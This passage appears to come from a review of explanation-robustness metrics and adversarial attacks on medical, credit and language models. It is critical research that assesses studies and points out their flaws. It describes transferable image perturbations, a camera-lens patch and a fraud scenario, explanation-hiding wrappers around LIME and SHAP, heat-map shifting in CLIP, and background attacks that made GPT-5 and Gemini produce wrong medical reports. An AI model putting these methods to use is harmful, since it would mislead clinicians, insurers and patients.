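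For small differences between scanners, the average change may be more relevant than the worst one. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) bases its stability score on the average change under random noise, where 1 means no change. Adding noise often makes no sense for categorical data. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola instead compared each record with similar ones in the test set.

### A map that never changes

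Yeh and colleagues point out that a constant explanation has the best possible maximum sensitivity. For example, a method that produces the same heat map for every X-ray has a maximum sensitivity of zero but explains nothing.

ERIG can approach this extreme. It uses a softmax to turn the squared gradients at each step into weights, and a temperature setting controls how evenly the weights are spread. At very high temperatures, all pixels get nearly the same credit. When Myana and colleagues raised the temperature, the maps became much more stable and kept getting less noisy, but their faithfulness and overlap with the pictured object peaked at a temperature of about 3, then declined.

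Stability scores therefore need a measure of faithfulness beside them. Yeh and colleagues proposed infidelity, which tests whether the attributions predict what happens when the input changes by some random amount u:

infidelity = average of [Σᵢ hᵢuᵢ − (f(x) − f(x − u))]².

The first term is the drop in the score that the attributions predict, and the second is the actual drop. Lower is better.

The result depends on which input changes the researcher tests. At (1.00, 0.99) in the lung example, reducing the left input by 0.001 reduces the score by 0.001. The gradient predicts this exactly, while the Shapley value, converted to a slope of 0.505, predicts about half. Setting the left input to zero reduces the score by only 0.01, because the right lung is almost as cloudy. The gradient predicts a drop of 1.00 and the Shapley value a drop of 0.505, which is closer but still far off. Yeh and colleagues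 prove more generally that the gradient minimises infidelity for tiny changes to single features, and that Shapley values minimise it for a particular way of removing groups of features.

They also tested whether low infidelity helps people. Each image had a bird or frog in one half and a caption in the other. One classifier relied only on the picture and another only on the caption, and 16 people used the explanations to work out which was which. They were right 47% of the time with the plain gradient, 53% with integrated gradients and 88% with an explanation designed to minimise infidelity. However, the researchers built that last explanation around removing exactly one half of the image, which gave it an advantage on this question.

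Two other measures depend only on which features an explanation selects as important. Sufficiency is the drop in the model's score when only those features remain, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the drop when they are removed, so higher is better. If an explanation selects the left lung at (1.00, 0.99), its sufficiency is a perfect 0, but its comprehensiveness is a poor 0.01. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that researchers should justify their choice of measure by the explanation's purpose.

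It is also unclear how often making an explanation more stable makes it less faithful. SmoothGrad averages the attribution maps of many noisy copies of an input. On handwritten digits, Yeh and colleagues found that it reduced the gradient's maximum sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84, improving both. But when Myana and colleagues revealed pixels in order of their attribution and tracked how quickly the model's confidence rose, SmoothGrad came last of six methods on all six networks. Sarpong and Commey suggest that the real conflict is between faithfulness at the input and faithfulness averaged over its neighbourhood.

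### An audit of food security models

Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026) combined stability and faithfulness into one trust score in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*. They tested it on models that predict the severity of chronic malnutrition in Madagascar's regions. The data had only 253 records, each with 83 features such as rainfall and rice production. They trained a random forest, boosted decision trees (XGBoost) and a small neural network, and explained the predictions with SHAP and LIME.

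Researchers added random noise to 30 test records ten times and measured how much each feature's share of the credit for the prediction changed. They then replaced the most important features with their average values and recorded the effect on the prediction. The first test gives a stability score, the second gives a faithfulness score, and the trust score is the average of the two.

SHAP on XGBoost had the highest stability, 0.978 out of 1. But some of its explanations gave every feature a score of zero, because the model was almost certain of its prediction. To avoid dividing by zero, Ralinirina and colleagues added a tiny constant to every score, which turns an all-zero explanation into one that credits all 83 features equally. Two such explanations are identical, so they count as perfectly stable. They recognise that these explanations are uninformative and conclude that near-perfect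 prediction scores do not guarantee useful explanations.

The faithfulness half of the trust score has a more basic problem. Its formula is

1 − |f(x) − f(x without its top features)| / |f(x)|,

leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero. The paper says that a value near 1 means removing the top features noticeably changes the prediction, but the formula gives the opposite. If the prediction falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the score is 0.11, and if it falls only to 0.89, the score is 0.99. The reported scores mostly fall as more features are removed, which fits the formula and not the description.

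This error can change which method scores higher. For the original neural network, LIME has a trust score of 0.812 and SHAP has 0.729. When each faithfulness score is subtracted from 1 to correct the direction, SHAP scores higher, at 0.47 to LIME's 0.43.

### Is the method or the model at fault?

A bad sensitivity score could mean that either the attribution method or the model is unreliable. Ghorbani and colleagues mainly blame the model. The maps before and after a perturbation each describe the network's slopes correctly, so the method is "doing what it is supposed to do".

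An explanation map that changes can still be accurate, but a doctor could find it useless. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that how stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. A developer looking for faults in a model needs to see its unstable behaviour. Someone who wants to learn about the disease needs the features that the model uses consistently, so the explanation may have to be even more stable than the model.

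A sensitivity score can depend on the explanation method as well as the model. For SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME, *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) derives a Lipschitz constant that grows with the model's steepest gradient and shrinks when the method averages over wider noise. A single score for one method on one model therefore doesn't separate the model's effect from the method's.

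### The constant-shift test

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) found a way to isolate the method in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*. They added the same constant image m to every input and adjusted the network to cancel it. A unit in the first layer normally computes w·x + b. If its constant b becomes b − w·m, then

w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b.

The researchers used two versions of a digit classifier with 98.3% accuracy. The first took pixel values from 0 to 1, and the second took the same digits with values from −1 to 0. Every later calculation is the same in both versions, and so are the predictions and the gradients.

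The plain gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for both versions, but gradient times input, layer-wise relevance propagation, and integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline did not. With gradient times input, a black background pixel gets no credit in the first version, where its value is 0, but can get a lot in the second, where its value is −1.

Integrated gradients passed when the baseline was black in both versions. But choosing a checkerboard as the constant image could make a checkerboard appear in the heat map, even with the baseline set to the darkest pixel value.

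The model cannot be the cause here, since it treats each digit exactly as before. For integrated gradients, the problem is arguably the choice of baseline more than the formula. An all-zero image is black in the first version and white in the second, so the two maps explain the prediction relative to different baselines.

Passing the test does not make a method stable. The plain gradient passes, but small perturbations can easily disrupt its maps.

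### Comparing only inputs with similar outputs

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Robustness* that the usual tests count a model's weaknesses against the attribution method. If a perturbation changes the model's output, the explanation should probably change too. Their network misclassified about half of the copies of one image with random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel, and 85% with noise of up to 0.06. *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (2023) raises the same objection to maximum sensitivity.

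Their measure, output similarity-based robustness, compares x only with inputs x + δ that the model puts in the same class and that satisfy

|s(x + δ) − s(x)| ≤ c and ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ρ,

where s is the score of the predicted class before softmax, and c and ρ are chosen limits. The result is the average of ‖h(x + δ) − h(x)‖₂ over these inputs, so lower is better.

To produce such inputs, they trained a separate generative adversarial network for each image. One network generates images while a second learns to distinguish them from copies of the original. Additional training terms keep the predicted class the same and control the change in its score.

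Kiourti and colleagues trained an accurate and an inaccurate model on each of three datasets, stopping the inaccurate ones after one or two passes through the training data. The accurate and inaccurate models reached accuracies of 99.1% and about 69% on MNIST digits, 83.9% and 56.9% on CIFAR-10, and 94.5% and 76.5% on chest X-rays showing COVID-19, pneumonia or neither. They reasoned that a measure of attribution methods should rank them in the same order for both models.

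The older sensitivity measure did not:

- On MNIST, SmoothGrad moved from second place with the accurate model to first with the inaccurate one, overtaking the plain gradient.
- On CIFAR-10, integrated gradients moved from last place to fourth.
- On chest X-rays, guided backpropagation fell from third place to last.

With the new measure, the methods ranked in the same order for both models on every dataset. SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but the least faithful, while integrated gradients and gradient times input were less robust than SmoothGrad and more faithful. A constant map would get a perfect score on the new measure too, so explanations still need to be tested for faithfulness.

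Kiourti and colleagues are right that a test should check the model's outputs. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* does this more simply, by accepting a random perturbation only if the predicted class stays the same and the confidence stays similar.

The consistent ranking is weaker evidence than it seems, because the formula does not rescale the attributions. A method whose scores are always small would look robust on both models. The limit on the outputs was also loose. With two classes, c = 5 would allow the predicted class's lead to fall from 6 to 1, which lowers confidence from 99.8% to 73%.

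A model can give two inputs the same output for different reasons. Both inputs in the lung example score 1.00, so the new measure would penalize the gradient for flipping. But lowering the left input by 0.01 reduces the score at (1.00, 0.99) and has no effect at (0.99, 1.00), so the gradient correctly reflects a change in the model's dependence on the left lung.

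## What has been found in medical, credit and language models?

Most of the evidence on medical images comes from calculated attacks. Tests of language models mostly use changes that patients make themselves, such as typing errors.

### Medical images

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) tested models for three of the best-known uses of medical deep learning: detecting diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, pneumothorax in chest X-rays and melanoma in skin photographs. Each model was a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, first trained on everyday photographs. The attacks could change each pixel by at most ε = 0.02, about 5 grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the researchers judged the changes imperceptible.

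In one version of the attack, the researchers had full access to the model and used its gradients to calculate the perturbations. In the other, they trained a second ResNet-50 for the same task, calculated the perturbations using that model, and passed the altered images to the first. The table gives accuracy, with average confidence in brackets.

| Images | Eye photographs | Chest X-rays | Skin photographs |
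|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% (90.4%) | 94.9% (96.1%) | 87.6% (94.1%) |
| Altered with full access | 0% (100%) | 0% (100%) | 0% (100%) |
| Altered using the second model | 0.01% (90.9%) | 15.1% (92.6%) | 37.9% (92.0%) |

When an attacker had full access to the models, they got every altered image wrong and were more confident than on the originals, so a clinic that double-checked only low-confidence cases would have checked none of these.

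The models also scored the diseased images below the healthy ones almost without exception, so reversing every answer would have given a nearly perfect diagnosis. Blur or a faulty scanner would be unlikely to cause this, because ordinary damage removes information from an image and pushes a model towards guessing. These perturbations instead pushed each image towards the wrong answer.

In *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022) asked whether hospitals would be safer with simpler networks. They examined heat maps, which Finlayson and colleagues did not test, as well as predictions. They compared a plain five-layer network, CBR-LargeT, with ResNets of 8, 20, 32 and 50 layers on chest X-rays, skin photographs and cross-sectional scans of the retina. The table shows accuracy before and after an attack with full access to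 the network.

| Network | Chest, ε = 1 | Skin, ε = 0.1 | Retina, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBR-LargeT | 96.4% → 88.4% | 96.4% → 92.6% | 96.3% → 78.4% |
| ResNet-8 | 97.4% → 15.1% | 95.5% → 53.3% | 95.5% → 55.9% |
| ResNet-20 | 97.5% → 7.1% | 95.0% → 38.2% | 95.0% → 35.2% |
| ResNet-32 | 97.4% → 0.4% | 95.1% → 41.8% | 95.1% → 38.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 96.9% → 0.8% | 95.2% → 43.6% | 95.2% → 36.1% |

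All five networks were about equally accurate on unaltered images, so a hospital that tested them only on such images would have had no reason to prefer the simplest one. Rodriguez and colleagues recommend that hospitals without the expertise to defend a larger model choose the smallest one that performs adequately.

The advice may be sound, but the table makes the evidence for it look stronger than it is. For each type of image, the researchers chose the ε at which the gap between the most and least robust networks was widest. Among the ResNets with 20, 32 and 50 layers, the smaller ones were not consistently more robust. CBR-LargeT also lacks the shortcut connections that define a ResNet, so its simplicity may not be the only reason it did better. Rodriguez and colleagues mention another study in which architecture made little difference, although that study tested only large networks and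 applied the same perturbation to every image.

The values of ε probably refer to grey levels out of 255, since the experiments went up to ε = 10. If so, changing each pixel by at most one grey level reduced ResNet-50's accuracy on chest X-rays from 97% to under 1%. The skin attack changed each pixel by at most a tenth of a grey level, so saving the picture as an ordinary image file with 8 bits per colour would round every pixel back to its original value. An attacker would have to feed the altered numbers straight into the model.

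CBR-LargeT's heat maps concentrated on medically relevant regions and changed little under attack. ResNet-50's maps spread over areas unrelated to the disease, and some of them also changed very little under attack. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that ResNet-50 relies on non-robust features, so a small input change can make its prediction wrong without visibly changing the heat map that explains it. However, they show only a few example images and did not measure how similar the maps were.

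### A chest X-ray audit from 2026

*Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* adapted DenseNet121, a 121-layer network, using 600 chest X-rays showing COVID-19, another pneumonia or neither, and tested it on 150 others. The paper's authors work on a decision-support system for 264 primary health centres in Oyo State, Nigeria.

At ε = 0.021, accuracy fell from 89.3% to 62.0% (95% confidence interval 54.2% to 69.8%). Guessing would give 33.3%. The table breaks the result down by the patient's true condition.

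| True condition | Unaltered | ε = 0.021 |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 100% | 72% |
| Other pneumonia | 90% | 70% |
| Neither | 78% | 42% |

After the attack, the network assigned 24 of the 50 patients with neither condition and 13 of the 50 COVID-19 patients to "other pneumonia". The researchers are most concerned about the healthy patients, because unnecessary treatment could overwhelm a small clinic. They did not report the network's confidence or examine its heat maps.

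This attack used a single gradient step, so the result probably understates what an attacker with full access could do. Finlayson and colleagues used 20 steps with nearly the same budget and reduced accuracy to zero, though on different networks and tasks. The single step may also explain why accuracy was slightly higher at ε = 0.043 (64.0%) than at 0.021, although the difference was three images and could be due to chance.

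The authors also argue that clinical AI may already be in its "adversarial danger zone" in routine use, since compression and scanner calibration can change pixels by about as much as an adversarial attack does. But they did not test compressed images or different scanners, and random changes usually do far less harm than calculated ones of the same size. Larger ordinary variation can still do serious damage, as Mouton and colleagues found when they added artificial corruptions such as blur and noise to retinal scans.

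### Many vulnerable models, but not always invisible changes

Researchers have repeated such attacks on many other kinds of medical image. *Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis* lists accuracy losses of up to 30% on mammograms, 75% on skin images and 90% on X-rays and CT scans of patients with suspected COVID-19. The loss on the COVID-19 images varied by network, reaching 90% for VGG-16 and 63% for Inception v3.

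Some of these results involve perceptible changes. In the mammogram experiment, a standard measure of structural similarity fell below 0.2, where 1 means two images are identical. A radiologist would almost certainly notice a change that large, so the result provides little evidence about hidden errors.

An attack can also change a single pixel by a large amount. *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* reports that this could cause wrong classifications in nearly all the types of medical image tested, both grey and colour. This shows that almost every dataset contains vulnerable images, but not that they are common. In a lung-scan experiment listed in the watermarking paper, one-pixel changes lowered accuracy by only 2% to 3%, while a gradient-based attack that could change every pixel lowered it by 36%.

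### Heart traces and health questionnaires

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as a series of voltages. At 500 measurements per second, ten seconds from one electrode pair gives a model 5,000 inputs, so small changes can add up much as they do across the pixels of an image. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* notes that attackers can also construct universal perturbations, single patterns that fool a network when added to any sample. An attacker who tampered with a recording device could use the same pattern on every patient instead of calculating a new change for each one.

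Questionnaires have far fewer inputs, and a person can read all of them. In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems*, Liu (2025) attacked a model that predicts whether someone will die within four years. One network chooses which question to ask next, and another predicts the outcome from the answers. The model used 50 features from a US health survey and was 89% accurate.

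That accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because only 4.5% of the people in the data died within the four years, and predicting survival for everyone would have been right 95.5% of the time. The model did rank people by risk better than chance, scoring 0.86 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Liu had full access to the model and ran six kinds of attack on 1,000 records that it had classified correctly. The features ran from −1 to 1, and the smallest change allowed was 0.1, or 5% of the range. If ages ran from 18 to 85, that would be about three years. At this size, the weakest attack flipped 18% of the predictions and the strongest flipped 37%.

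The paper's main figures are higher, at 33% to 65%, because they average over seven sizes of change. The largest, 2.0, was enough to move any answer from one end of its scale to the other. Liu acknowledges that a clinician could easily spot some of the larger changes, such as a 20-year-old recorded as 60.

Liu checked the altered records against 247 medical rules to keep them plausible, and reports a 97.6% success rate. That figure means 41 of the 42 combinations of attack and size passed an initial check. It doesn't measure how many individual records a doctor would find believable. Some rules also look doubtful. One capped systolic blood pressure at 140 for people under 60, which would exclude many real patients with high blood pressure.

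In 2018, Finlayson and colleagues' attacks with full access to the model succeeded on every image. Liu instead attributes success rates of 15% to 25% to them, and concludes from these rates that models using tabular data are more vulnerable than image models. The 2018 results suggest the opposite. The questionnaire model seems more likely to have been the harder target, though the tasks and budgets differ too much for a firm comparison.

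### Reasons for refusing credit

Credit models also predict a rare event from a few dozen tabular features, so similar attacks might work on them, though Liu did not test a credit model. Explanations matter more directly in lending than in most medical uses because US law requires lenders to tell refused applicants the specific main reasons for the refusal, and a lender might take those reasons from SHAP or LIME.

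Such reasons can differ completely between nearly identical applicants. Suppose a model refuses anyone whose debt payments exceed 40% of income or whose oldest account is less than 24 months old. The SHAP baseline is an approved applicant with a debt ratio of 30% and a 60-month-old account. Two applicants each have a 23-month-old account, but their debt ratios are 40.1% and 39.9%.

| Applicant's debt ratio | Decision | Credit to debt ratio | Credit to account age |
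|---|---|---|---|
| 40.1% | Refused | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 39.9% | Refused | 0 | 1 |

For the first applicant, either feature alone is enough for a refusal, so SHAP attributes the refusal equally to both. For the second, only the account age matters. A lender using these scores would tell the first applicant that debt accounted for half of the refusal, but reducing the debt to 39.9% would not change the decision.

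Shapley values were steady in the lung example because the model's output changed gradually, but here the output jumps at a threshold and the Shapley values jump with it. Many models for tabular data combine hundreds of decision trees, each built from similar thresholds. Crossing one threshold would normally have a smaller effect in such a model, but an applicant can be close to several at once.

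LIME's explanations can also vary because it fits its linear model to randomly generated records. Unless the lender fixes the random numbers, two runs on the same application can give the applicant different reasons.

How often this affects real applicants depends on how many are close to a threshold that matters. A high stability score would not answer this question, because uninformative explanations can also receive high scores, as they did for the malnutrition models.

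A lender could also distort the reasons deliberately. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that software wrapped around a model can control what LIME and SHAP report, so an unfair model can appear fair (described in Babadi and Karimipour, 2026, *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*). Testing small input changes might not reveal the problem, because the lender changes the model rather than the applicant's data.

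### Tone, typing and dialect in language models

Patients write to language models in their own words, so their messages can differ even when the medical facts are the same. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, tested whether such differences affect the models' medical advice. They used about 200 patient messages, some from artificial cancer cases and others from a Reddit forum where doctors answer questions. They removed cases in which the patient's sex would matter medically.

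The researchers altered each message in nine ways. Some alterations changed the patient's stated gender or tone, while others added typing errors, exclamation marks or extra spaces, or changed the capitalisation. They then asked four models whether the patient should manage the problem at home, come in for a visit, or be given a test or other medical resource. The models were GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and the medical model Palmyra-Med.

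The table shows results for seven of the changes on the question about managing at home. The figures are percentage-point differences from the unaltered messages, averaged over the four models. The last column includes only shifts towards less care.

| Change to the message | Changed advice | Less care |
|---|---|---|
| More colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 |
| More uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 |
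| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 |

All the shifts in this table are statistically significant except the 1.0 for less care after typing errors. Advice about visits and medical resources changed less often. For extra spaces, the increases were 0.9 points for visits and a non-significant 0.3 for resources.

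The colourful messages had the largest effect, but the effect of extra spaces is better evidence of an error. To make the messages colourful, Llama 3 rewrote them with words such as "wow" and "really", which made the cancer messages about 15% longer. A patient who describes pain more forcefully or sounds unsure may be giving a doctor useful information. Extra spaces change how the model divides the text into tokens, but they don't change what the message means to a person.

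The effects also differed by gender. With extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients. MIT News reported that the changes led the models to wrongly advise a higher percentage of women not to seek medical care, as judged by human doctors.

A second experiment used 1,333 cases in which the model diagnosed a patient through simulated conversations or summaries. Accuracy also fell after the changes in these cases, so the problem is not limited to yes-or-no questions about single messages. The study compared the models' advice but did not measure their confidence or use feature attributions.

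### Do people react to the same changes?

Doctors may also respond to a patient's tone, so a fair test compares models with people. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) put the same three questions to four language models and 36 medical students, whom the paper calls clinicians. Some of the 800 texts changed the patient's gender or the writing style, and others were conversations or summaries that GPT-4 produced from the original cases. Three students answered each question about each text, and no student saw two versions of the same case.

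The paper concludes that the models were more sensitive than people to gender and style. It bases this on mutual information, which measures how well the answer to the original message predicts the answer to the altered one. Mutual information was significantly higher for the students than for the models, which the researchers interpret as a sign of more stable decisions.

But mutual information depends on how varied the answers are. A model that answers "no" to every message never changes its advice, yet its mutual information is zero because there is no variation to predict. If 2% of the answers are "yes", mutual information can be at most 0.10, compared with 0.69 if half are. The language models almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended medical resources, so they would have scored low even if their answers had been perfectly stable. The comparison therefore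 does not establish that people gave more stable answers than the models.

The students and models differed more clearly in the advice itself. The students recommended managing at home about 37% more often than the models. Conversations and summaries also led the students to recommend fewer medical resources and more care at home, but the models' advice did not shift in the same way. Automatic summaries could therefore change doctors' decisions even if the language model never recommends a treatment. Some of these changes may be reasonable, since a summary can leave out details that matter.

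### Nigerian Pidgin and other variations

The 2026 X-ray audit also included a small test of dialect, in which two models had to choose among the same three diagnoses for 20 cases written in Standard English, Nigerian Pidgin and Yoruba-inflected English. The models were Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and N-ATLAS, an open model for Nigerian languages and Nigerian-accented English.

| Version of the case | Llama 3.1 accuracy | N-ATLAS accuracy | Llama 3.1 agreement with English | N-ATLAS agreement with English |
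|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 80% | 85% | | |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 65% | 55% | 85% | 50% |
| Yoruba-inflected English | 60% | 75% | 80% | 60% |

N-ATLAS gave a different diagnosis for half of the Pidgin cases, even though the facts were the same. According to the paper, this may be because its training used the formal Pidgin of BBC broadcasts more than the kind people speak in clinics. Both models were set to give repeatable answers, so random sampling does not explain the changes.

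The test had only 20 cases, though, so Llama 3.1's fall from 80% to 65% is a difference of three cases. The results are too imprecise to show which model is safer, but they are a reason to run a larger test in the languages that patients use. Translation also changes nearly every word, so it is a much larger input change than a typing error.

Earlier parts of a conversation can also affect a model's answer. *Same Facts, Different Updates*, a 2026 machine learning conference paper, examines models that divide a medical resource between two people. The researchers added one sentence of contrasting information about a patient and either showed the model its previous answer or hid it. The new medical information may justify a new answer, but it should count equally whether or not the model can see its old one.

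GPT-4 and Llama 3 are well behind the leading models, so the exact rates in the 2025 studies probably do not apply to current systems. The tests are easy to repeat, since adding spaces to a message requires no special access or expertise.

### Moving the heat map in a vision-language model

Vision-language models take in both images and text. CLIP, one of the most widely used, represents an image and a caption as two lists of numbers and measures how similar they are. It can also compare each small patch of an image with a word such as "bench". Colouring the patches by similarity gives a heat map of which parts of the image best match the word.

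Babadi and Karimipour developed an attack called X-Shift, which changes this heat map while trying to keep the prediction the same. In one example, CLIP still recognised a bench after the attack, but the heat map had moved from the bench to the background. They tested three versions of CLIP on photographs from three public collections. They describe the change to the images as imperceptible, and in their direct comparison with other attacks they limited it to 4 grey levels out of 255.

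They measured the overlap between the most highlighted patches before and after the attack. The table converts their scores into the share of those patches that stayed highlighted.

| Photographs | Highlighted patches that stayed |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | 62–71% |
| MS-COCO | 71–76% |
| Flickr30k | 84–93% |

These changes are more modest than one would expect from the paper's conclusion that explanations "can be arbitrarily manipulated". On average, most of the highlighted patches stayed the same, and on Flickr30k nearly all did. The attack changed some explanations more. For a photograph of an airplane, only about 37% of the patches stayed highlighted, and the prediction did not change.

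The small changes in probability also do not establish that predictions stayed the same. The largest change in any class probability averaged at most 0.004, but CLIP's probabilities in these experiments seem to have been very close together. In conventional attacks run for comparison, changes of 0.0014 to 0.0061 accompanied a different prediction, so a change of 0.004 could be enough to switch the answer. X-Shift did preserve the prediction in the two examples where the researchers explicitly checked.

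Another experiment, in which the researchers removed parts of the attack to see which ones mattered, raises doubts about why the map moved. Without the part designed to move the map, about 84% of the highlighted patches stayed highlighted, compared with 88% under the full attack. The map therefore changed slightly more without that part. The researchers interpret the results the opposite way, treating higher overlap as a larger shift, although they define lower overlap as stronger manipulation.

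Images altered to fool one version of CLIP also changed the heat maps of the others, but usually by less. Babadi and Karimipour did not compare X-Shift with random noise of the same size, so random noise alone might cause some of the movement in the maps. Their example of a pneumonia diagnosis with a misplaced heat map is hypothetical, since all the experiments used everyday photographs.

Even with these reservations, the results extend the finding by Ghorbani and colleagues to a newer kind of model. CLIP's explanation comes directly from comparing image patches with words, without the gradients that make many other heat maps unstable, but it can still change while the prediction stays the same.

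### Wrong reports from models that attackers cannot inspect

In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) attacked medical image descriptions rather than heat maps. They used 1,000 images, including X-rays, MRI scans and ultrasounds, and changed only the background outside the region of medical interest, by at most 16 grey levels out of 255.

Researchers used publicly available versions of CLIP to calculate small changes to images, then gave the altered images to six other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose weights are not public. In one example, a report of a possible brain tumour became a report of a normal scan. In another, the report changed from a possible mole-like growth to suspected melanoma.

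A language model scored how far each report had changed in a medically plausible but wrong way. The average scores, which are not error rates, were 0.79 for InternVL and 0.75 for QwenVL, two open models, and about 0.47 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reducing the allowed image change from 8 grey levels to 4 lowered Gemini's score only from 0.34 to 0.33, so part of the score may reflect mistakes the model would have made on the original images.

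In the paper's text, the new attack on GPT-5 has a combined score of 0.408 for wrong reports and image similarity, compared with 0.225 for the best earlier attack. But the results table lists an earlier attack with a score of 0.33, so the improvement was probably smaller than claimed.

Three medical interns rated how well the altered images preserved the originals' quality. Their average rating was 3.5, presumably out of 5, so the changes may not have been completely invisible. Ghosh and colleagues also argue that reasoning models resist the attack better, since Gemini and a medical reasoning model had lower scores than the open models. That might be true, but these models differ in many other ways, including their image encoders, which could also explain the lower scores.

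### How realistic are the attacks?

Most of the evidence on calculated changes depends on full access to the model, which makes an attack much easier. Rodriguez and colleagues, the 2026 X-ray audit and Liu all used the gradients of the model under attack. Babadi and Karimipour call X-Shift a "grey-box" attack because it does not modify the model or use its training data, but it still needs gradients. Access to gradients is realistic for CLIP, whose weights anyone can download, but less realistic for a hospital's private system.

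The exceptions show that attackers do not always need full access to a model. Finlayson and colleagues' second attack reduced accuracy on eye photographs to almost zero without using the target model's gradients. The conditions were favourable, because the attackers' model had the same architecture and did the same task as the target. Finlayson and colleagues point out that many medical systems start from the same few public networks, which would make it easier for an attacker to build a similar model. Ghosh and colleagues provide the stronger evidence, since they had no inside knowledge of GPT-5 or Gemini.

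Most of these attacks also require someone to alter the digital image after the scanner produces it and before the model receives it. Finlayson and colleagues also tested a visible patch that works on any image, and suggested that a dishonest doctor could fix one to a camera lens. The patch reduced accuracy to below 10% on all three tasks, even when they had designed it on a different model. As a control, they pasted in parts of real images that strongly suggested the desired diagnosis, and accuracy stayed between 67.5% and 92.1%. Anyone looking at the image would see the patch, so it could work only where no one checks the images.

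The most likely motive for attacking a medical model is money. Finlayson and colleagues imagine an insurer that pays for skin surgery only if a model confirms the diagnosis. A dishonest dermatologist could then alter images of borderline cases, on which even specialists might disagree, to get that confirmation. Substituting another patient's photograph would be simpler, but the insurer could detect it by comparing the photograph with earlier images of the real patient. An adversarial perturbation leaves the patient's identifying features in place.

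These scenarios are hypothetical, and there are often easier ways to commit fraud. Finlayson and colleagues describe how some providers already choose billing codes that pay more than the treatment justifies, which takes no machine learning. Attacking an image becomes more attractive if payment depends on the model's answer and no doctor reviews it.

*Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) brought the issue to a wider audience in the journal *Science*. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2019) said when it announced the article that adversarial examples had "yet to make a significant impact in the wild".

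None of the experiments described above measured how often such errors happen in deployed systems. Laboratory success rates for attacks don't measure this because they don't include how often people use those attacks. Tests of ordinary variation, such as extra spaces in patients' messages, come closer to measuring this. Gourabathina and colleagues note that Epic, a large supplier of health records software, had already deployed GPT-4 to help write messages to patients. But they used their own questions, and no doctor reviewed the answers before scoring, so their rates may not match those in Epic's system.

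A lack of reported incidents is only weak evidence that these errors are rare. A hospital normally runs a model once on each image or message, so no one would find out if a slightly different version of that input would have produced another answer.

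## Why do human reviewers miss these errors?

A reviewer usually sees the input, the prediction and perhaps a confidence score and a heat map. A perturbation can leave all of these looking normal. Catching the error then depends mostly on whether the reviewer can work out the right answer without the model.

### When the image looks normal

An invisible perturbation gives a radiologist no reason to suspect the image, but it also leaves the visible anatomy unchanged. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) argue in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* that an expert may catch this kind of attack easily, because the wrong output contradicts what the image shows. If a model reports "pneumothorax, 0.99" for a healthy chest, a radiologist who looks at the lungs will find no air around them and can disagree with the model without knowing that someone altered the image.

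Zhou and colleagues did not test this argument, and it holds only if an expert reads the image and the finding is clear. A clinic that uses the model because it has no radiologist would have no expert to catch the error. In the fraud that Finlayson and colleagues imagined, the dermatologist alters images of borderline cases, on which specialists might disagree anyway.

The expert must also be willing to overrule the model. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, asked clinicians to tell melanomas from harmless moles with a model's help. When the model was wrong, the clinicians agreed with it 63% of the time, although they could see the image. Some of them would have made the same mistake alone, so not all of this agreement was over-reliance. These were also ordinary model errors, which probably occur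 more often on difficult images. An adversarial perturbation can make a model misclassify an easy image, and clinicians might overrule the model more often in such cases.

### Predictions that no one can check by eye

The argument fails for predictions about the future. Suppose a model uses a mammogram with no visible cancer to estimate a woman's risk of developing it within five years, and a perturbation raises the estimate from 2% to 20%. A radiologist can confirm there is no tumour, but that is consistent with both estimates.

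Waiting five years would not show whether the estimate was wrong either. Four out of five women with a true risk of 20% would still be free of cancer, so one healthy patient is little evidence of an error. Reviewers would have to compare predictions with outcomes for many patients, and a few altered images would barely affect the totals.

Credit models have the same problem, since no one can tell from an application whether the applicant will repay. The questionnaire model that Liu attacked, which predicts death within four years, has it too. With tabular data, a reviewer can at least check the inputs against other records. An age that is wrong by three years looks normal on a form, but it does not match the patient's date of birth.

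This reason for missed errors follows from the argument by Zhou and colleagues. None of the trials below tested it.

### Does high confidence mislead reviewers?

When Finlayson and colleagues had full access to the models, their attacks produced wrong answers with an average confidence of 100%. A reviewer who relied on the confidence score would accept all of these wrong answers.

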